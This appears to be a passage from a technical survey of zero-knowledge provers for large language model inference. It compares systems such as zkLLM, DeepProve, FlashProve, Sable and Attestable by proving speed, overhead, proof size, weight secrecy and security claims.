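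If the provider waits until the reply is finished, a single pass can cover all 2,000 tokens and a prompt of up to 48 tokens. Proving that pass takes 803 seconds, or just over 13 minutes. zkLLM proves only the pass, so a proof of the reply would also have to show that each token had the highest score. With Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, this requires about 66 million comparisons. They should add little time, since the pass already includes 6.7 billion softmax exponentials.

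Thirteen minutes is still a long wait for a chat reply, but it is short enough for many audits. zkLLM could have proved the reply this quickly in 2024 on a single GPU from 2020.

### Other provers, from ZKTorch to DeepProve

The question of what one proof covers also arises with other systems. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) is a general tool that turns many kinds of neural networks, including image models, into proofs. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is a faster prover designed specifically for models like GPT-2. The table below gives their speeds alongside those of zkLLM, zkAgent and DeepProve, but it does not rank the systems, because the models range from 124 million to 13 billion parameters.

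| Prover | Model | Hardware | Tokens in one proof | Proving time or rate | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-13B | One A100 GPU | 2,048 | 803 s | 0.39 s |
| ZKTorch | Llama-2-7B | 64-thread CPU server | 1 | 2,646 s | 2,646 s |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | CPU server | Probably 32 | 21.8 s | 0.68 s |
| zkAgent, earlier version | GPT-2 | CPU server | 512 | 205 s | 0.40 s |
| zkAgent, later version | GPT-2 | CPU server | 512 | 154 s | 0.30 s |
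| DeepProve | GPT-2 | CPU server | Whole text | 174 tokens/min | 0.34 s |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 270M | CPU server | Whole text | 86 tokens/min | 0.70 s |

Chen and colleagues measured ZKTorch's 2,646 seconds on Llama-2-7B with an input of one token, so the work of proving 7 billion weights was not spread over more tokens. The figure looks like an extreme outlier when cited as the time per token, as Karvonen and colleagues do. zkLLM took 620 seconds for a model of the same size and 2,048 tokens. It ran on a GPU, while ZKTorch used a CPU server with 4 TB of memory, so the two times don't show how the systems would compare on equal terms. Chen and colleagues do not report how ZKTorch's time grows with the length of the text, so their figure is a poor basis for estimating the time needed to prove a long reply.

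Qu and colleagues report that their prover, zkGPT, was about 185 times as fast as ZKML, the older tool based on a general-purpose circuit. They reduced the number of rounding steps that need a range check and found a way to prove many layers at the same time. The proof is only 101 kB. The proving time of 21.8 seconds is for one pass, which produces one new token. Xia and colleagues infer from the matrix sizes that the text had 32 tokens. Sanjaya's team later measured between 141 and 161 seconds for zkGPT with 64 tokens. Doubling the length is unlikely to explain the whole increase, so the two tests probably differed in other ways too.

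Wang and colleagues compared zkAgent with a token-by-token use of zkGPT. For 512 tokens, they found that zkAgent produced its single proof 767 times as fast, which implies a proving time of about 44 hours for zkGPT. Checking took 0.42 seconds instead of 73 minutes because the verifier checked one proof rather than 512. The counts for GPT-2 above suggest that proving the whole text at once speeds up proving by a factor of about 200. If so, the remaining factor of about four comes from other improvements in the prover.

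zkAgent also covers agents, which are models that call other programs while they work. An agent's transcript includes search results or program output that the model did not write, so zkAgent attaches separate proofs of where this material came from. For one session with a coding assistant, the complete proof took 99.74 seconds to generate and 0.28 seconds to check.

Ordinary conversations can benefit in the same way. If each of ten exchanges adds 400 tokens, proving the whole conversation after every exchange covers 22,000 tokens in total, while proving it once at the end covers 4,000. But with a single proof, the user has no proof of the first reply until the conversation is over.

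Gailly and colleagues describe DeepProve as 20 to 60 times as fast as the previous best system. The upper figure fits a comparison that counts each zkGPT proof as one token. At 21.8 seconds per proof, zkGPT then proves 2.75 tokens per minute, while DeepProve proves 174. This count is fair for someone who wants a complete reply proved, because zkGPT would need a new proof for each token. But if zkGPT's pass covered 32 tokens, it processed 88 tokens of text per minute, about half of DeepProve's rate. Most of the 60-fold gain would then come from proving the whole reply at once.

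DeepProve's measured speed also depends on the machine and on when timing starts. The table gives the highest rates that Gailly and colleagues achieved on the faster of two servers. On the slower one, the best rates were about 128 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 64 for Gemma 3. Lagrange Labs' project page for *DeepProve* lists only 67 and 27 tokens per minute for 512-token texts on a 24-core server.

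When Xia and colleagues repeated the Gemma 3 test with 24 processor threads, they measured 57 tokens per minute, close to the 64 that the developers reported. However, DeepProve starts its timer only after it has run the integer model and recorded the witness. That step took two thirds of the 1,615-second total, and including it reduces the rate to 19 tokens per minute.

### Splitting one proof across machines

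A provider can get a whole-reply proof sooner by dividing the work among several machines. Gailly and colleagues report that DeepProve reached 1,855 tokens per minute this way, 10.7 times its best single-machine rate for GPT-2. If both rates are for GPT-2 on the same type of server, matching the higher rate would take at least 11 servers, or more if splitting the proof adds overhead. DeepProve uses a great deal of memory, and splitting the proof also reduces the amount required on each machine.

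NanoZK splits the proof by layer. Like the system Sanjaya's team built, it links the parts through commitments to the values that pass between them, so different machines can prove the layers at the same time. The proofs for a 12-layer model total about 83 kB.

Wang tested NanoZK only on parts of a model or on layers much narrower than GPT-2's, which have 768 values per token. The speeds for GPT-2 are projections:

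| Task | Hardware | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, 128 values per token | CPU | 94 s | Measured |
| One layer, 768 values per token | GPU | 68 s | Projected |
| 12 layers, one after another | GPU | 14 min | Projected |
| 12 layers at the same time | 12 GPUs | 2 min | Projected |

A complete layer with 256 values per token already needed more than the test computer's 64 GB of memory. Wang estimated the time at 768 values by extrapolating from the smaller tests and assuming that a GPU would add elliptic-curve points 15 to 30 times as fast as the CPU. The upper end comes from published results for sums of more than a million points, but NanoZK's sums are smaller.

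The gain from parallel work is uncertain too. On the CPU, giving every layer its own worker made proving only 2.66 times as fast, because the workers competed for the same cache memory. Wang expects separate GPUs to avoid this problem. If they did not, the projected 14 minutes would fall to about five minutes instead of two.

Using more machines shortens the wait but does not reduce the total cost. Twelve GPUs working for 68 seconds each use about as much GPU time as one GPU working for 14 minutes, so at the same hourly price they cost about the same. In practice, splitting the work usually increases the proving overhead by adding some work or idle time. Wang's projection of two minutes on 12 GPUs amounts to 24 GPU-minutes, 10 more than a single GPU would need.

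Lagrange, which develops DeepProve, distributes proofs over a network of independent operators and advertises a lower cost per proof. Splitting a proof does not reduce the total computation, but the price could fall if these operators have cheaper hardware or if the smaller parts can run on machines with less memory.

A prover can reduce its total work only by sharing work or leaving some out. Proving a whole reply in a single pass shares the work on the weights among all its tokens, and FlashProve's batches of 24 share fixed work among requests. The prover in *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves only a sample of a model's layers, which takes less work but might let a cheating provider escape detection.

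## Provers for models of 30 to 400 billion parameters

Three provers from 2026 handle models of the size that companies offer to customers, and each runs on a single GPU. Anthropic announced FlashProve on 2 November, with results for Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's 400-billion-parameter model. In the same month, Tomer Solberg of MoonMath.ai, the company behind Sable, published results for three Qwen models with 30 to 32 billion parameters. The start-up Attestable had reported speeds for Google's Gemma 4 31B in August, without releasing its prover or naming its proof system.

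| | FlashProve | Sable | Attestable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen2.5-32B | Gemma 4 31B |
| GPU | One H100 | One RTX PRO 6000 | One H100 |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens | 16K tokens |
| Tokens covered per second | 17–111 | 41–65 | 53–77 |
| Proof size | 18.78 MB | 135–346 MiB | 4.35–7.92 MiB |
| Checking time | 17–21 s | From 19 s | 0.16–0.65 s |
| Keeps the weights secret | Yes | No | Yes, according to the company |
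| Public code | Yes | Yes | None as of August |

The speeds count every token a proof covers, whether or not the proof shows that the model chose it. FlashProve and Sable differ widely in how many of the covered tokens they prove the model chose.

### Proving a mixture of experts

Llama 4 Maverick is a mixture of experts, which uses only a small part of its weights for each token. In such a model, some or all layers contain many alternative sets of matrices, called experts, and a small matrix called the router scores the experts for each token. Solberg describes how this works in Qwen3-30B-A3B, the mixture of experts that Sable covers. Each of its 48 layers has 128 experts, and each token goes to the eight with the highest scores. The layer then adds up the eight results, giving more weight to experts with higher scores.

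A prover can skip the experts that a token did not use. For Maverick, this leaves about 16 billion of 400 billion parameters per token, or 4%. Razzaq lists this as one of three engineering choices behind FlashProve's speed, along with batching and keeping the weights outside the GPU.

The proof also has to cover the routing, because a provider could otherwise send tokens to whichever experts were cheapest to run. In Sable, the prover shows that the router's scores are correct and that the selected experts have the eight highest scores. If two experts have the same score, the lower-numbered expert ranks higher, so only one selection is correct.

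The saving is smaller than you would expect from the 4% figure, because different tokens use different experts. Each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B sends each token to 8 of its 128 experts, so in a text of 4,096 tokens, each expert processes an average of 256. The sumcheck work on each expert's weight matrices is therefore spread over only about 256 tokens, compared with all 4,096 in an ordinary layer.

Sable's times reflect this. Proving 4,096 tokens takes 84.7 seconds for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 92.5 seconds for Qwen2.5-32B, although Qwen2.5-32B uses about ten times as many parameters per token. The difference is probably also small because every Sable proof opens the commitment to all the weights, including those of experts that few tokens used. FlashProve handles experts more efficiently. Solberg calculates that Sable's time per active parameter and token on Qwen3-30B-A3B is 6 to 11 times FlashProve's.

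### How FlashProve fits 400 billion weights on one GPU

FlashProve comes from Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, a company that develops proof systems for blockchains. They tested it on a version of Maverick with 4-bit weights. Even at this precision, the weights take up about 200 GB, too much for the 80 GB of memory on a single H100.

The prover therefore keeps the weights in the host computer's memory and copies them to the GPU one layer-sized segment at a time, replacing each segment once the GPU has finished with it. This is why one H100 is enough for proving, whereas Anthropic used eight to serve the same model at 8-bit precision.

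Each segment can serve many requests while it is on the GPU, so FlashProve works on requests in batches. Razzaq gives throughput for three batch sizes, from which the other columns follow if every request fills the maximum of 1,024 tokens:

| Requests in the batch | Throughput | Time for the batch | GPU time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.41 tokens/s | 59 s | 59 s |
| 24 | 111.23 tokens/s | 221 s | 9.2 s |
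| 64 | 123.31 tokens/s | 531 s | 8.3 s |

The first two rows fit a pattern of about 52 seconds of fixed work per batch plus 7 seconds per request, which predicts 503 seconds for a batch of 64, slightly less than the measured time. A batch of 24 therefore already gets most of the benefit of batching. Even an unlimited batch size would reach only about 145 tokens per second. Batches of 64 are also unreliable on 80 GB cards, so 24 is the practical size.

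Pogorelec reports that proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as serving the model with vLLM, a widely used serving program. The ratio was 94 at the heaviest load tested, because servers process more tokens per second when they handle many requests at once. The prover did not slow down at this load. Multiplying FlashProve's 111 tokens per second by these ratios suggests that each serving GPU processed about 8,000 tokens per second on average and 10,500 at the heaviest load.

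To prove every request, a provider would need 72 to 94 proving GPUs for each GPU that serves customers, or 576 to 752 for one server with eight H100s. Razzaq nevertheless describes FlashProve as orders of magnitude faster than earlier open-source systems on the same model.

### The 1,024-token window and the single checked token

FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens per request, including the prompt and reply. In English this is about 750 words, enough for a short question and answer but not for a long document or most sessions with a coding assistant.

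A provider can't avoid the limit by splitting a long text into pieces. The model's output at token 1,500 depends on all the tokens before it, and a proof that began at token 1,025 would only show what the model outputs without the first 1,024 tokens as input. Longer windows would also slow FlashProve because they add attention scores.

By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the highest-scoring token after the text in the window and does not show where that text came from. A provider could therefore generate a 300-token reply with a cheaper model, run Maverick only to find the next token, and still produce a valid proof for that token.

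To prove all 300 tokens to this standard, the provider would need 300 proofs, each for a text one token longer than the last. With a prompt of 700 tokens, all the texts would fit in the window. At 9.2 seconds each, the proofs would take about 46 minutes of GPU time instead of 9 seconds. The customer would download 5.6 GB instead of 19 MB, and checking would take 85 minutes instead of 17 seconds.

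The default is adequate when the answer is a single token, such as when a model labels a message safe or unsafe. For longer replies, the optional setting is the practical choice. It checks every token, but less strictly.

### FlashProve's two verifiers and its proofs in Lean

A proof is only as trustworthy as the program that checks it, and the security flaw in zkLLM showed that such programs are easy to get wrong.

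To reduce this risk, FlashProve's developers used Lean to prove that its protocol is sound, zero-knowledge and complete (an honest prover's proof passes). Any mathematical error would therefore have to be in the definitions or theorem statements, not in the reasoning.

Pogorelec explains that the software includes two verifiers. One is a fast C++ program for everyday use. The other runs in Lean and is much slower, but it is proven to accept only claims that the soundness theorem covers. The two gave the same answer on every test proof. This is good evidence that the C++ program is right, though tests cannot rule out an unusual forged proof that only the C++ program would accept. An auditor could run the Lean verifier in a dispute.

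A correct theorem about one output token could still mislead a reader who assumed it covered the whole reply, so Anthropic provides an interactive tool to help people read the Lean statements themselves.

The prover's code has no machine-checked proofs of correctness. This matters less for soundness than for secrecy, because a faulty prover can't make a correct verifier accept a false claim. But if a bug caused the prover to reuse a random number or send a value without hiding it, the proof could pass every check and still reveal something about the weights. A company with valuable weights would need to audit the code by conventional means.

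Sable has no machine-checked proofs. Solberg argues for its soundness in ordinary mathematical prose, supports the argument with tests on forged proofs, and names a machine-checked version as future work.

### Proving random sampling in Sable

A Sable proof covers a complete reply, including random sampling and the decision to stop. To make sampling provable, the integer model turns each token's score into a whole number between 0 and 4,096, with 4,096 for the highest-scoring token. It then treats these numbers as lengths laid end to end and uses the random seed to pick a position along them, which determines the next token.

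Suppose only three tokens have numbers above zero:

| Token | Number | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| mat | 4,096 | 0–4,095 |
| sofa | 2,048 | 4,096–6,143 |
| roof | 1,024 | 6,144–7,167 |

The program hashes the seed together with the token's place in the reply to get a fraction between 0 and 1. If the fraction is 0.7, the position is 0.7 × 7,168, rounded down to 5,017, so the model writes "sofa". The prover shows that the numbers before "sofa" add up to no more than 5,017 and that the total including "sofa" is higher, which can be true of only one token.

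Because of the rounding, Sable assigns zero to any token less than about 1/8,192 as likely as the top one. The model can therefore never pick such a token, though an ordinary model occasionally would, and a reply containing one would fail verification.

### Three runs through the model

Qwen2.5-32B's intermediate values for a text of 4,096 tokens would take more than 300 GB at four bytes each, but Solberg's GPU has 96 GB of memory. Sable therefore recomputes each layer's values instead of storing them.

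In the first run, the prover goes through the model from input to output, commits to each layer's values and then discards them. It hashes these commitments to get the random numbers for the lookup arguments, so it cannot begin the lookups until it has committed to every layer.

The second run goes backward, from the reply to the prompt. For each layer, Sable recomputes the values, runs sumcheck and the lookup arguments, and deletes the values again. At the end, a hash selects the positions where the verifier will check the commitments, and Sable computes each layer a third time to reveal the values at those positions.

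Recomputing a layer requires only its weights and its input. The input is 5,120 numbers per token, or 21 million for the whole text, while the layer has about 1.3 billion intermediate values. A prover that keeps only the inputs therefore needs about one sixtieth of the storage required to keep all the intermediate values.

Sable also saves time within each layer. Checking that the intermediate values satisfy the model's equations requires the same values as the first and largest step of the lookup argument, so Solberg merged the two tasks into a single sumcheck. This helps because the largest lookup steps are already close to the limit of how fast the GPU can read its memory.

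Sable also saves time by using a small finite field. The first round of a sumcheck is about half of the work, and Sable does it entirely on 31-bit numbers. The values become elements of the larger field, which take longer to multiply, only after the first random number.

### Sable's times and costs

Solberg ran all the tests on one RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, a workstation GPU:

| Model | Text | Proving time | Tokens per second |
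|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 44 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Four texts of 4,096 tokens | 253 s | 65 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 tokens | 398 s | 41 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4,096 tokens | 121.8 s | 34 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4,096 tokens | 84.7 s | 48 |

Qwen3-32B takes almost a third longer to prove than Qwen2.5-32B, even though the two have about the same number of parameters and layers. It has 64 attention heads per layer instead of 40, so there are 60% more attention scores to prove, and it normalizes the queries and keys of each head before comparing them.

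Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens with Solberg's own software for the integer model. In Solberg's test with 32 requests, FP8 processed prompts 2.6 times as fast as the integer model, so the ratio would be more than 100 for a provider that currently uses FP8.

At public rental prices, the GPU time for a 4,096-token proof costs 6.4 cents, or roughly $16 per million tokens. This implies a rental price of about $2.50 per hour. Proving four texts together would reduce the cost to about 4.4 cents each, and the single text of 16,384 tokens would cost about 28 cents. These costs would matter little for an occasional audit, but adding 6.4 cents to every request would greatly increase the price of using a model this size.

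The prover also needs up to 188 GB of host memory, less than FlashProve. Anyone can repeat the measurements, because Solberg released the prover, the verifier and the test scripts under an open-source licence.

### Shrinking a 135 MiB proof

For Qwen2.5-32B and one text of 4,096 tokens, the proof is 134.8 MiB and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. Across the three models, proofs range from 106 to 477 MiB and checking times from 19 to 56 seconds. An auditor can manage these sizes and times, although storing 1,000 proofs would take at least 110 GB. The proofs are too large to attach to every message in a chat.

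An earlier version of the 4,096-token proof was 360 MiB. Solberg reduced its size mainly by arranging the data so that different sets of values share columns and hash-tree paths. The verifier now calls the hash function 4.2 million times, down from 17.8 million.

These calls matter because Solberg wants to compress the proof further with recursion. In a recursive system, the prover runs the verifier's program on the large proof and produces a second, much smaller proof showing that the program accepted the large one. The customer downloads and checks only the second proof. But the prover has to account for every step the verifier took, and most of those steps are hashing.

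Solberg has built the circuit that proves hash calls. Checking its constraints takes 2.8 microseconds per call, or 12 seconds for 4.2 million calls, and would have taken 50 seconds for 17.8 million. The other parts of the verifier still need circuits, so Sable can't yet produce the small proof, and it is unknown how much computation recursion will take in the end.

### How Sable's proofs would leak secret weights

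Every Sable proof reveals a few of the encoded weights. In the earlier example, the error-correcting code extended the numbers 3 and 5 to 3, 5, 7 and 9. Someone who sees only the 7 and the 9 and knows their positions can extend the line backward to recover the 3 and the 5.

In Sable, a column can hold 2²³ weights, or about 8.4 million. The code doubles this to 2²⁴ values, and any half of them is enough to recover the column. The values come in 2²² groups of four, and each proof reveals 153 groups at random. After T proofs, an observer who has collected all of them can expect to hold this share of the groups:

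1 − e^(−153T/2²²)

The share reaches one half after about 19,000 proofs (T = 2²² × ln 2 / 153). If no random choice hit a group that an earlier proof had already revealed, 13,700 proofs would be enough. One GPU would take about 20 days to produce 19,000 proofs of 4,096 tokens, and 100 GPUs would take about five hours.

Solberg therefore intends the current version only for models whose weights are already public. Public weights also let anyone check that every weight lies between −127 and 127 and recompute the commitment. Sable's soundness depends on these bounds, because larger weights could cause sums to wrap around the prime. For a secret model, the provider would have to prove once per release that the weights are within this range.

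Provers can prevent the leak by mixing random numbers into the data before encoding it. In the example, the prover could add a random third number r and find the parabola that passes through 3, 5 and r at positions 0, 1 and 2. The value at position 3 is then 3r − 12. Because r is random, the verifier learns nothing about the 3 or the 5 from this value, as long as it never requests the value at position 0 or 1.

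However, one random number protects only one revealed value. The value at position 4 is 6r − 31, and someone who knows the values at positions 3 and 4 can cancel out r. Doubling the first of these and subtracting the other gives 7, which is twice the second secret number minus the first secret number. A prover that expects to reveal more values has to mix in more random numbers at the start.

This would explain why a FlashProve commitment has a limited life, which Solberg puts at 688,127 batches. At 24 requests per batch, that is 16.5 million requests, which matches Anthropic's figure of about 16 million. A provider that proved each request separately would use up the commitment after 688,127 requests.

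The limit is manageable in practice. A single GPU running continuously on batches of 24 would take almost five years to reach it. A thousand GPUs would reach it in less than two days, but making a new commitment takes only 39 minutes. Customers would then have to download the new 6.5 MB fingerprint and would need some assurance that it belongs to the same model as the old one.

### Attestable's unverified figures

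Attestable introduced itself publicly on 11 August 2026, when it announced $20 million in funding led by Altimeter Capital and TLV Partners. The company wrote that practical zero-knowledge proofs had been "considered impossible" and that it had solved the problem. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, an analysis by the IT company noze, compares this announcement with Attestable's more cautious technical post.

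In that post, Attestable reports tests with Gemma 4 31B on one H100. Its prover reached 53 tokens per second for one text of 16K tokens and 77 for four texts of 4K tokens. The proofs were 4.35 to 7.92 MiB, and a CPU checked them in 157 to 648 milliseconds. The company calls these "alpha results" and expects to improve them.

The post does not give the total proving time or how much memory the prover needs. If 16K means 16,384 tokens, the speeds imply about 309 seconds for the long text and 213 seconds for the four shorter ones. The maximum length is 16K tokens, whereas Gemma 4 31B itself accepts up to 256K.

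Unlike FlashProve and Sable, Attestable proves all non-linear operations in floating point and converts only the matrix products to integers, according to the post. This could keep the proved model closer to the original, but Attestable still rounds the inputs of matrix products to 8 bits, which causes most of Sable's accuracy loss.

noze points out that the company's descriptions of these limits are inconsistent. In one place it lists both the 16K window and the integer matrix products, in another it calls the 8-bit integers its "only current limitation", and in a third it says that almost all operations use floating point. The last statement can be true only of the number of different operations in the model. Matrix products account for most of the actual arithmetic.

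Attestable also claims 100 bits of security and resistance to quantum computers, but it has not published the information needed to assess either claim. According to noze, the missing details include the proof system, the finite field, the number of random checks and a soundness analysis. Using a tenth as many checks would make Sable's proofs far smaller but also far less secure. Without these details, outsiders can't tell whether Attestable's proofs are small because of a better design, recursion or weaker security.

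Attestable's reported speeds are plausible. Sable, tested on texts of the same lengths, reached 41 tokens per second on one long text and 65 on four short ones, compared with 53 and 77 for Attestable, though the GPUs and models differ. The slowdown on the long text was also similar, at 36% for Sable and 31% for Attestable. Sable shows that such speeds are possible for a model of about 30 billion parameters, but its proofs are much larger and do not hide the weights. Attestable claims similar speeds with small proofs and secret weights, but as of 12 August, noze had found nothing public that would let others repeat the tests.

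## How to compare published proving speeds

Developers measure their provers on different models, GPUs and text lengths, so tokens per second is a poor way to rank them. noze compares a 2025 preprint, which reports 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter model on one processor core, with Attestable, which reports 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model on an H100. The second rate is almost 8,000 times the first, but noze concludes that the ratio "measures no progress" because the hardware, models and conditions all differ.

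### Proving time per token and billion parameters

Solberg makes provers easier to compare by dividing the proving time by the number of tokens and by the number of parameters that each token uses. zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove 2,048 tokens on a 13-billion-parameter model, which gives

803 s ÷ 2,048 tokens = 392 ms per token

392 ms ÷ 13 = 30.2 ms per token per billion parameters

The same calculation for the other provers of large models gives the last column of this table:

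| Prover | Model (active parameters) | GPU | Tokens covered | Time | Hides the weights | Security | ms per token per billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-13B (13B) | A100 | 2,048 | 803 s | Yes | Elliptic curve, not quantum-resistant | 30.2 |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (16.2B) | H100 | 24 × 1,024 | 223 s | Yes | Hash-based, soundness proved in Lean | 0.56 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B (32.5B) | RTX PRO 6000 | 4 × 4,096 | 253 s | No | Error 2⁻¹⁰³, proven bounds | 0.48 |
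| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B (32.5B) | RTX PRO 6000 | 16,384 | 398 s | No | Error 2⁻¹⁰³, proven bounds | 0.75 |
| Sable | Qwen3-30B-A3B (3.3B) | RTX PRO 6000 | 4 × 4,096 | 182 s | No | Error 2⁻¹⁰³, proven bounds | 3.36 |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B (31B) | H100 | 4 × 4K | 213 s, implied | Yes, claimed | 100 bits, claimed | 0.42 |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B (31B) | H100 | 16K | 309 s, implied | Yes, claimed | 100 bits, claimed | 0.61 |

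By this measure, zkLLM takes 40 to 64 times as long as Sable does on Qwen2.5-32B. Part of the difference comes from the hardware, since Solberg's GPU has 3.5 times as many general-purpose cores as the A100 and runs them at a higher clock speed. If proving speed grows in proportion to the number of cores, zkLLM would take 11 to 18 times as long on equal hardware, or somewhat less after adjusting for clock speed. zkLLM also does extra work to hide the weights.

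Hardware matters less when comparing the three newest provers. Solberg estimated from published chip specifications that the RTX PRO 6000 is about as fast as an H100 for this kind of work.

Text length still affects proving time. In Sable's test on Qwen2.5-32B, attention compares about 100 million more pairs of tokens in the long text than in the four shorter texts combined, and proving the long text took 144 seconds longer. At that rate, sixteen texts of 1,024 tokens, FlashProve's maximum length, would take Sable about 217 seconds, or 0.41 ms per token per billion parameters. FlashProve takes 0.56 ms, but it also hides the weights, so this estimate doesn't show which design is more efficient.

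Batch size can change the result even more. For a single request, FlashProve's rate of 17 tokens per second works out to 3.6 ms, more than six times its result for a batch of 24.

For a mixture of experts, the result also depends on whether one counts only the active parameters or all of them. FlashProve's result is 0.023 ms when divided by all 400.7 billion parameters. Counting all parameters lowers Sable's result for Qwen3-30B-A3B from 3.36 to 0.36 ms, slightly better than its result for Qwen2.5-32B. Neither count is entirely fair, because some of the work depends on the active parameters and some, such as opening the commitment, depends on all the weights.

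The measure also makes provers look slower when they are tested on small models. In Liang and colleagues' tests, the same prover on the same GPU took about 245 ms per token per billion parameters for a 125-million-parameter model and 20 ms for a 13-billion-parameter one. zkAgent and DeepProve, the fastest provers for GPT-2, took 2,400 to 2,800 ms by the same measure, partly because they ran on CPUs and partly because GPT-2 is small.

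### How the baseline changes the overhead

Overhead is the proving time divided by the time taken to run the model, so it depends on how efficiently the model runs. Solberg's serving software took 1.86 seconds to process a text of 4,096 tokens, 16 of which it generated. Sable's proof took 92.5 seconds, an overhead of 50. SGLang, a widely used serving program, took about 1.06 seconds with the FP8 version of the model, which raises the overhead to almost 90.

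A provider that already serves FP8 should use the higher number. A provider that serves the integer model so that it can prove its replies should use the lower number, though that number would rise if someone wrote faster software for the integer model.

Slow serving software can make a prover's overhead look low. Sable's overhead for Qwen3-30B-A3B is 17 to 21, less than half its overhead for Qwen2.5-32B. Solberg explains that the serving software handles this model's experts inefficiently during generation, taking 201 ms per token, five times as long as for the larger Qwen3-32B. Measured against prefill alone, Sable's overhead for one 4,096-token text is 41.

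The balance between prompt and reply has an even larger effect. Sable's proving time depends on the total length of the text and hardly at all on how much of it the model generated. The time to run the model, on the other hand, depends heavily on the length of the reply, because a server generates tokens much more slowly than it reads them. The table below combines Sable's 92.5-second proof with SGLang's measured FP8 speeds to estimate the overhead for three requests, each with 4,096 tokens in total:

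| Prompt and reply | Server handles one request at a time | Server handles 32 requests at once |
|---|---|---|
| 4,080 + 16 tokens | 88 | 190 |
| 3,584 + 512 tokens | 4.5 | 69 |
| 1,024 + 3,072 tokens | 0.8 | 16 |

In the bottom left case, the proof takes less time than the reply, because generating 3,072 tokens one at a time takes about two minutes. Commercial servers handle many requests together, so the right-hand column is more realistic for them. Even there, the overhead is twelve times lower for the longest reply than for the shortest. These figures are estimates, because SGLang's speeds come from a test with prompts of 4,096 tokens and replies of 512.

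FlashProve's overhead also depends on how the serving GPUs are counted. The figure of 72 is the proving time on one GPU divided by the combined running time of all eight serving GPUs. Dividing by the server's running time instead would give 576.

The apparent overhead of proving Maverick's inference depends on which public speed record is used as the baseline. According to insideHPC's *AI Inference* (2025), NVIDIA ran the model on eight B200 GPUs, which are newer than the H100, and reached more than 1,000 tokens per second for a single user. When NVIDIA tuned the server for total output instead, it reached 72,000 tokens per second. Per GPU, these speeds are about 125 and 9,000 tokens per second, compared with FlashProve's 111, so the apparent overhead is about 1.1x or 81x. The higher figure is the relevant one for a provider that wants to prove all its traffic, although proving would probably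 be faster on a B200 too.

### What a fast figure can leave out

A prover's speed usually includes every token it processes, but the proof may check only a few of them. At its default settings, FlashProve checks one token per request, so a batch of 24 requests takes 223 seconds, or about nine seconds per checked token. Sable's rate was similarly low, at one every six seconds, because its test texts contained only 16 generated tokens each, but it could check thousands of generated tokens in the same text with almost no extra computation.

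Some fast proving times cover only part of the model. Song reports a 1.49-second proof for Qwen3-30B-A3B and a 450.2-second proof for Qwen3-0.6B, which has about a fiftieth as many parameters. The faster proof covers only one of the relations in Song's protocol and uses blocks of weights that the verifier is allowed to see. Other systems prove only a sample of layers or, like NanoZK, report the time for one layer. According to the NanoZK paper, as quoted by noze, "full soundness still requires verifying every layer".

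NanoZK's figure of 68 seconds for one GPT-2 layer is a projection from smaller tests on a CPU. In those tests, the time to prove attention rose from 0.9 seconds at a width of 16 to 184 seconds at 256. If it kept growing at that rate, attention at GPT-2's full width of 768 would take about 25 minutes on the CPU. The projection therefore depends heavily on the assumed speed-up from using a GPU.

Published times often exclude set-up. NanoZK takes about 6.3 seconds to prove the block of matrix products that follows attention, but roughly 43 seconds with set-up, according to noze. Sable's first proof on a new machine took 1,530 seconds instead of 92 because the software had to compile its GPU programs. This compilation happens once per machine and type of GPU, so it is reasonable to exclude it when measuring the speed of a prover in constant use, but it would be most of the wait for someone who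 needs only one proof.

Hiding the weights would add to Sable's proving time, but nobody has measured by how much. Even when a prover masks its data, there may be no complete argument that the masking works. Cryptographers usually show that it does by describing a simulator, a program that imitates the proofs without access to the secrets. If nobody can tell the imitations from real proofs, the real proofs reveal nothing about the secrets. Song's 450.2-second result comes from a version of the prover for which the simulator part of the argument is unfinished.

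Security levels can also rest on unproven assumptions. The number of random checks that a hash-based proof needs depends on how likely each one is to expose a false proof. Sable's 153 checks contribute about 73 bits of security, just under half a bit each, and a puzzle that the prover must solve adds another 30. Solberg relies only on proven bounds. Under a more optimistic conjecture, each check would count as almost one bit, so about 74 checks would appear to give the same security.

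Relying on a conjecture for security would affect Sable's proof size more than its speed. The values revealed by the checks take up 76 of the proof's 134.8 MiB, and about half of them would become unnecessary, but gathering them takes only 11 of the 92.5 seconds of proving time. Two hash-based provers with "100 bits of security" may therefore have very different proof sizes just because one relies on a conjecture.

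### Improvement since 2023

The claim that proving takes about 1,000 times as long as running a model goes back at least to *The Cost of Intelligence* (Cao, Cosby and colleagues, 2023). The team, at the start-up Modulus Labs, tested six proof systems on simple neural networks of various sizes and described the result as "on the order of a 1000x compute blowup".

The paper's measurements give a much lower ratio of proving time to running time. As noze points out, the network took about 0.008 seconds to run, and a proof with the best-suited method took 0.6 seconds, which is 75 times as long. The paper's cost formulas give the same ratio, although their absolute times differ from the stated ones by a factor of ten.

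The ratios of 75 from Cao and colleagues in 2023 and 72 from FlashProve in 2026 provide little evidence about whether provers have improved, because their baselines differ. Cao and colleagues compared their proofs with a single run of a small network. Anthropic used a commercial-scale model on a well-tuned server that handles many requests at once, which is a much harder baseline to match.

Proving times for a fixed model are more informative. Bing-Jyue Chen (2026) reports in *Speaking at AViD Workshop 2026* that the proving time for GPT-2 fell from 3,600 seconds per token to 1.5 seconds in three years, a 2,400-fold improvement, or about 13-fold per year. The 3,600-second figure is probably for ZKML, an older system that Chen helped develop, since zkGPT's reported speed-up over ZKML implies that ZKML took just over an hour.

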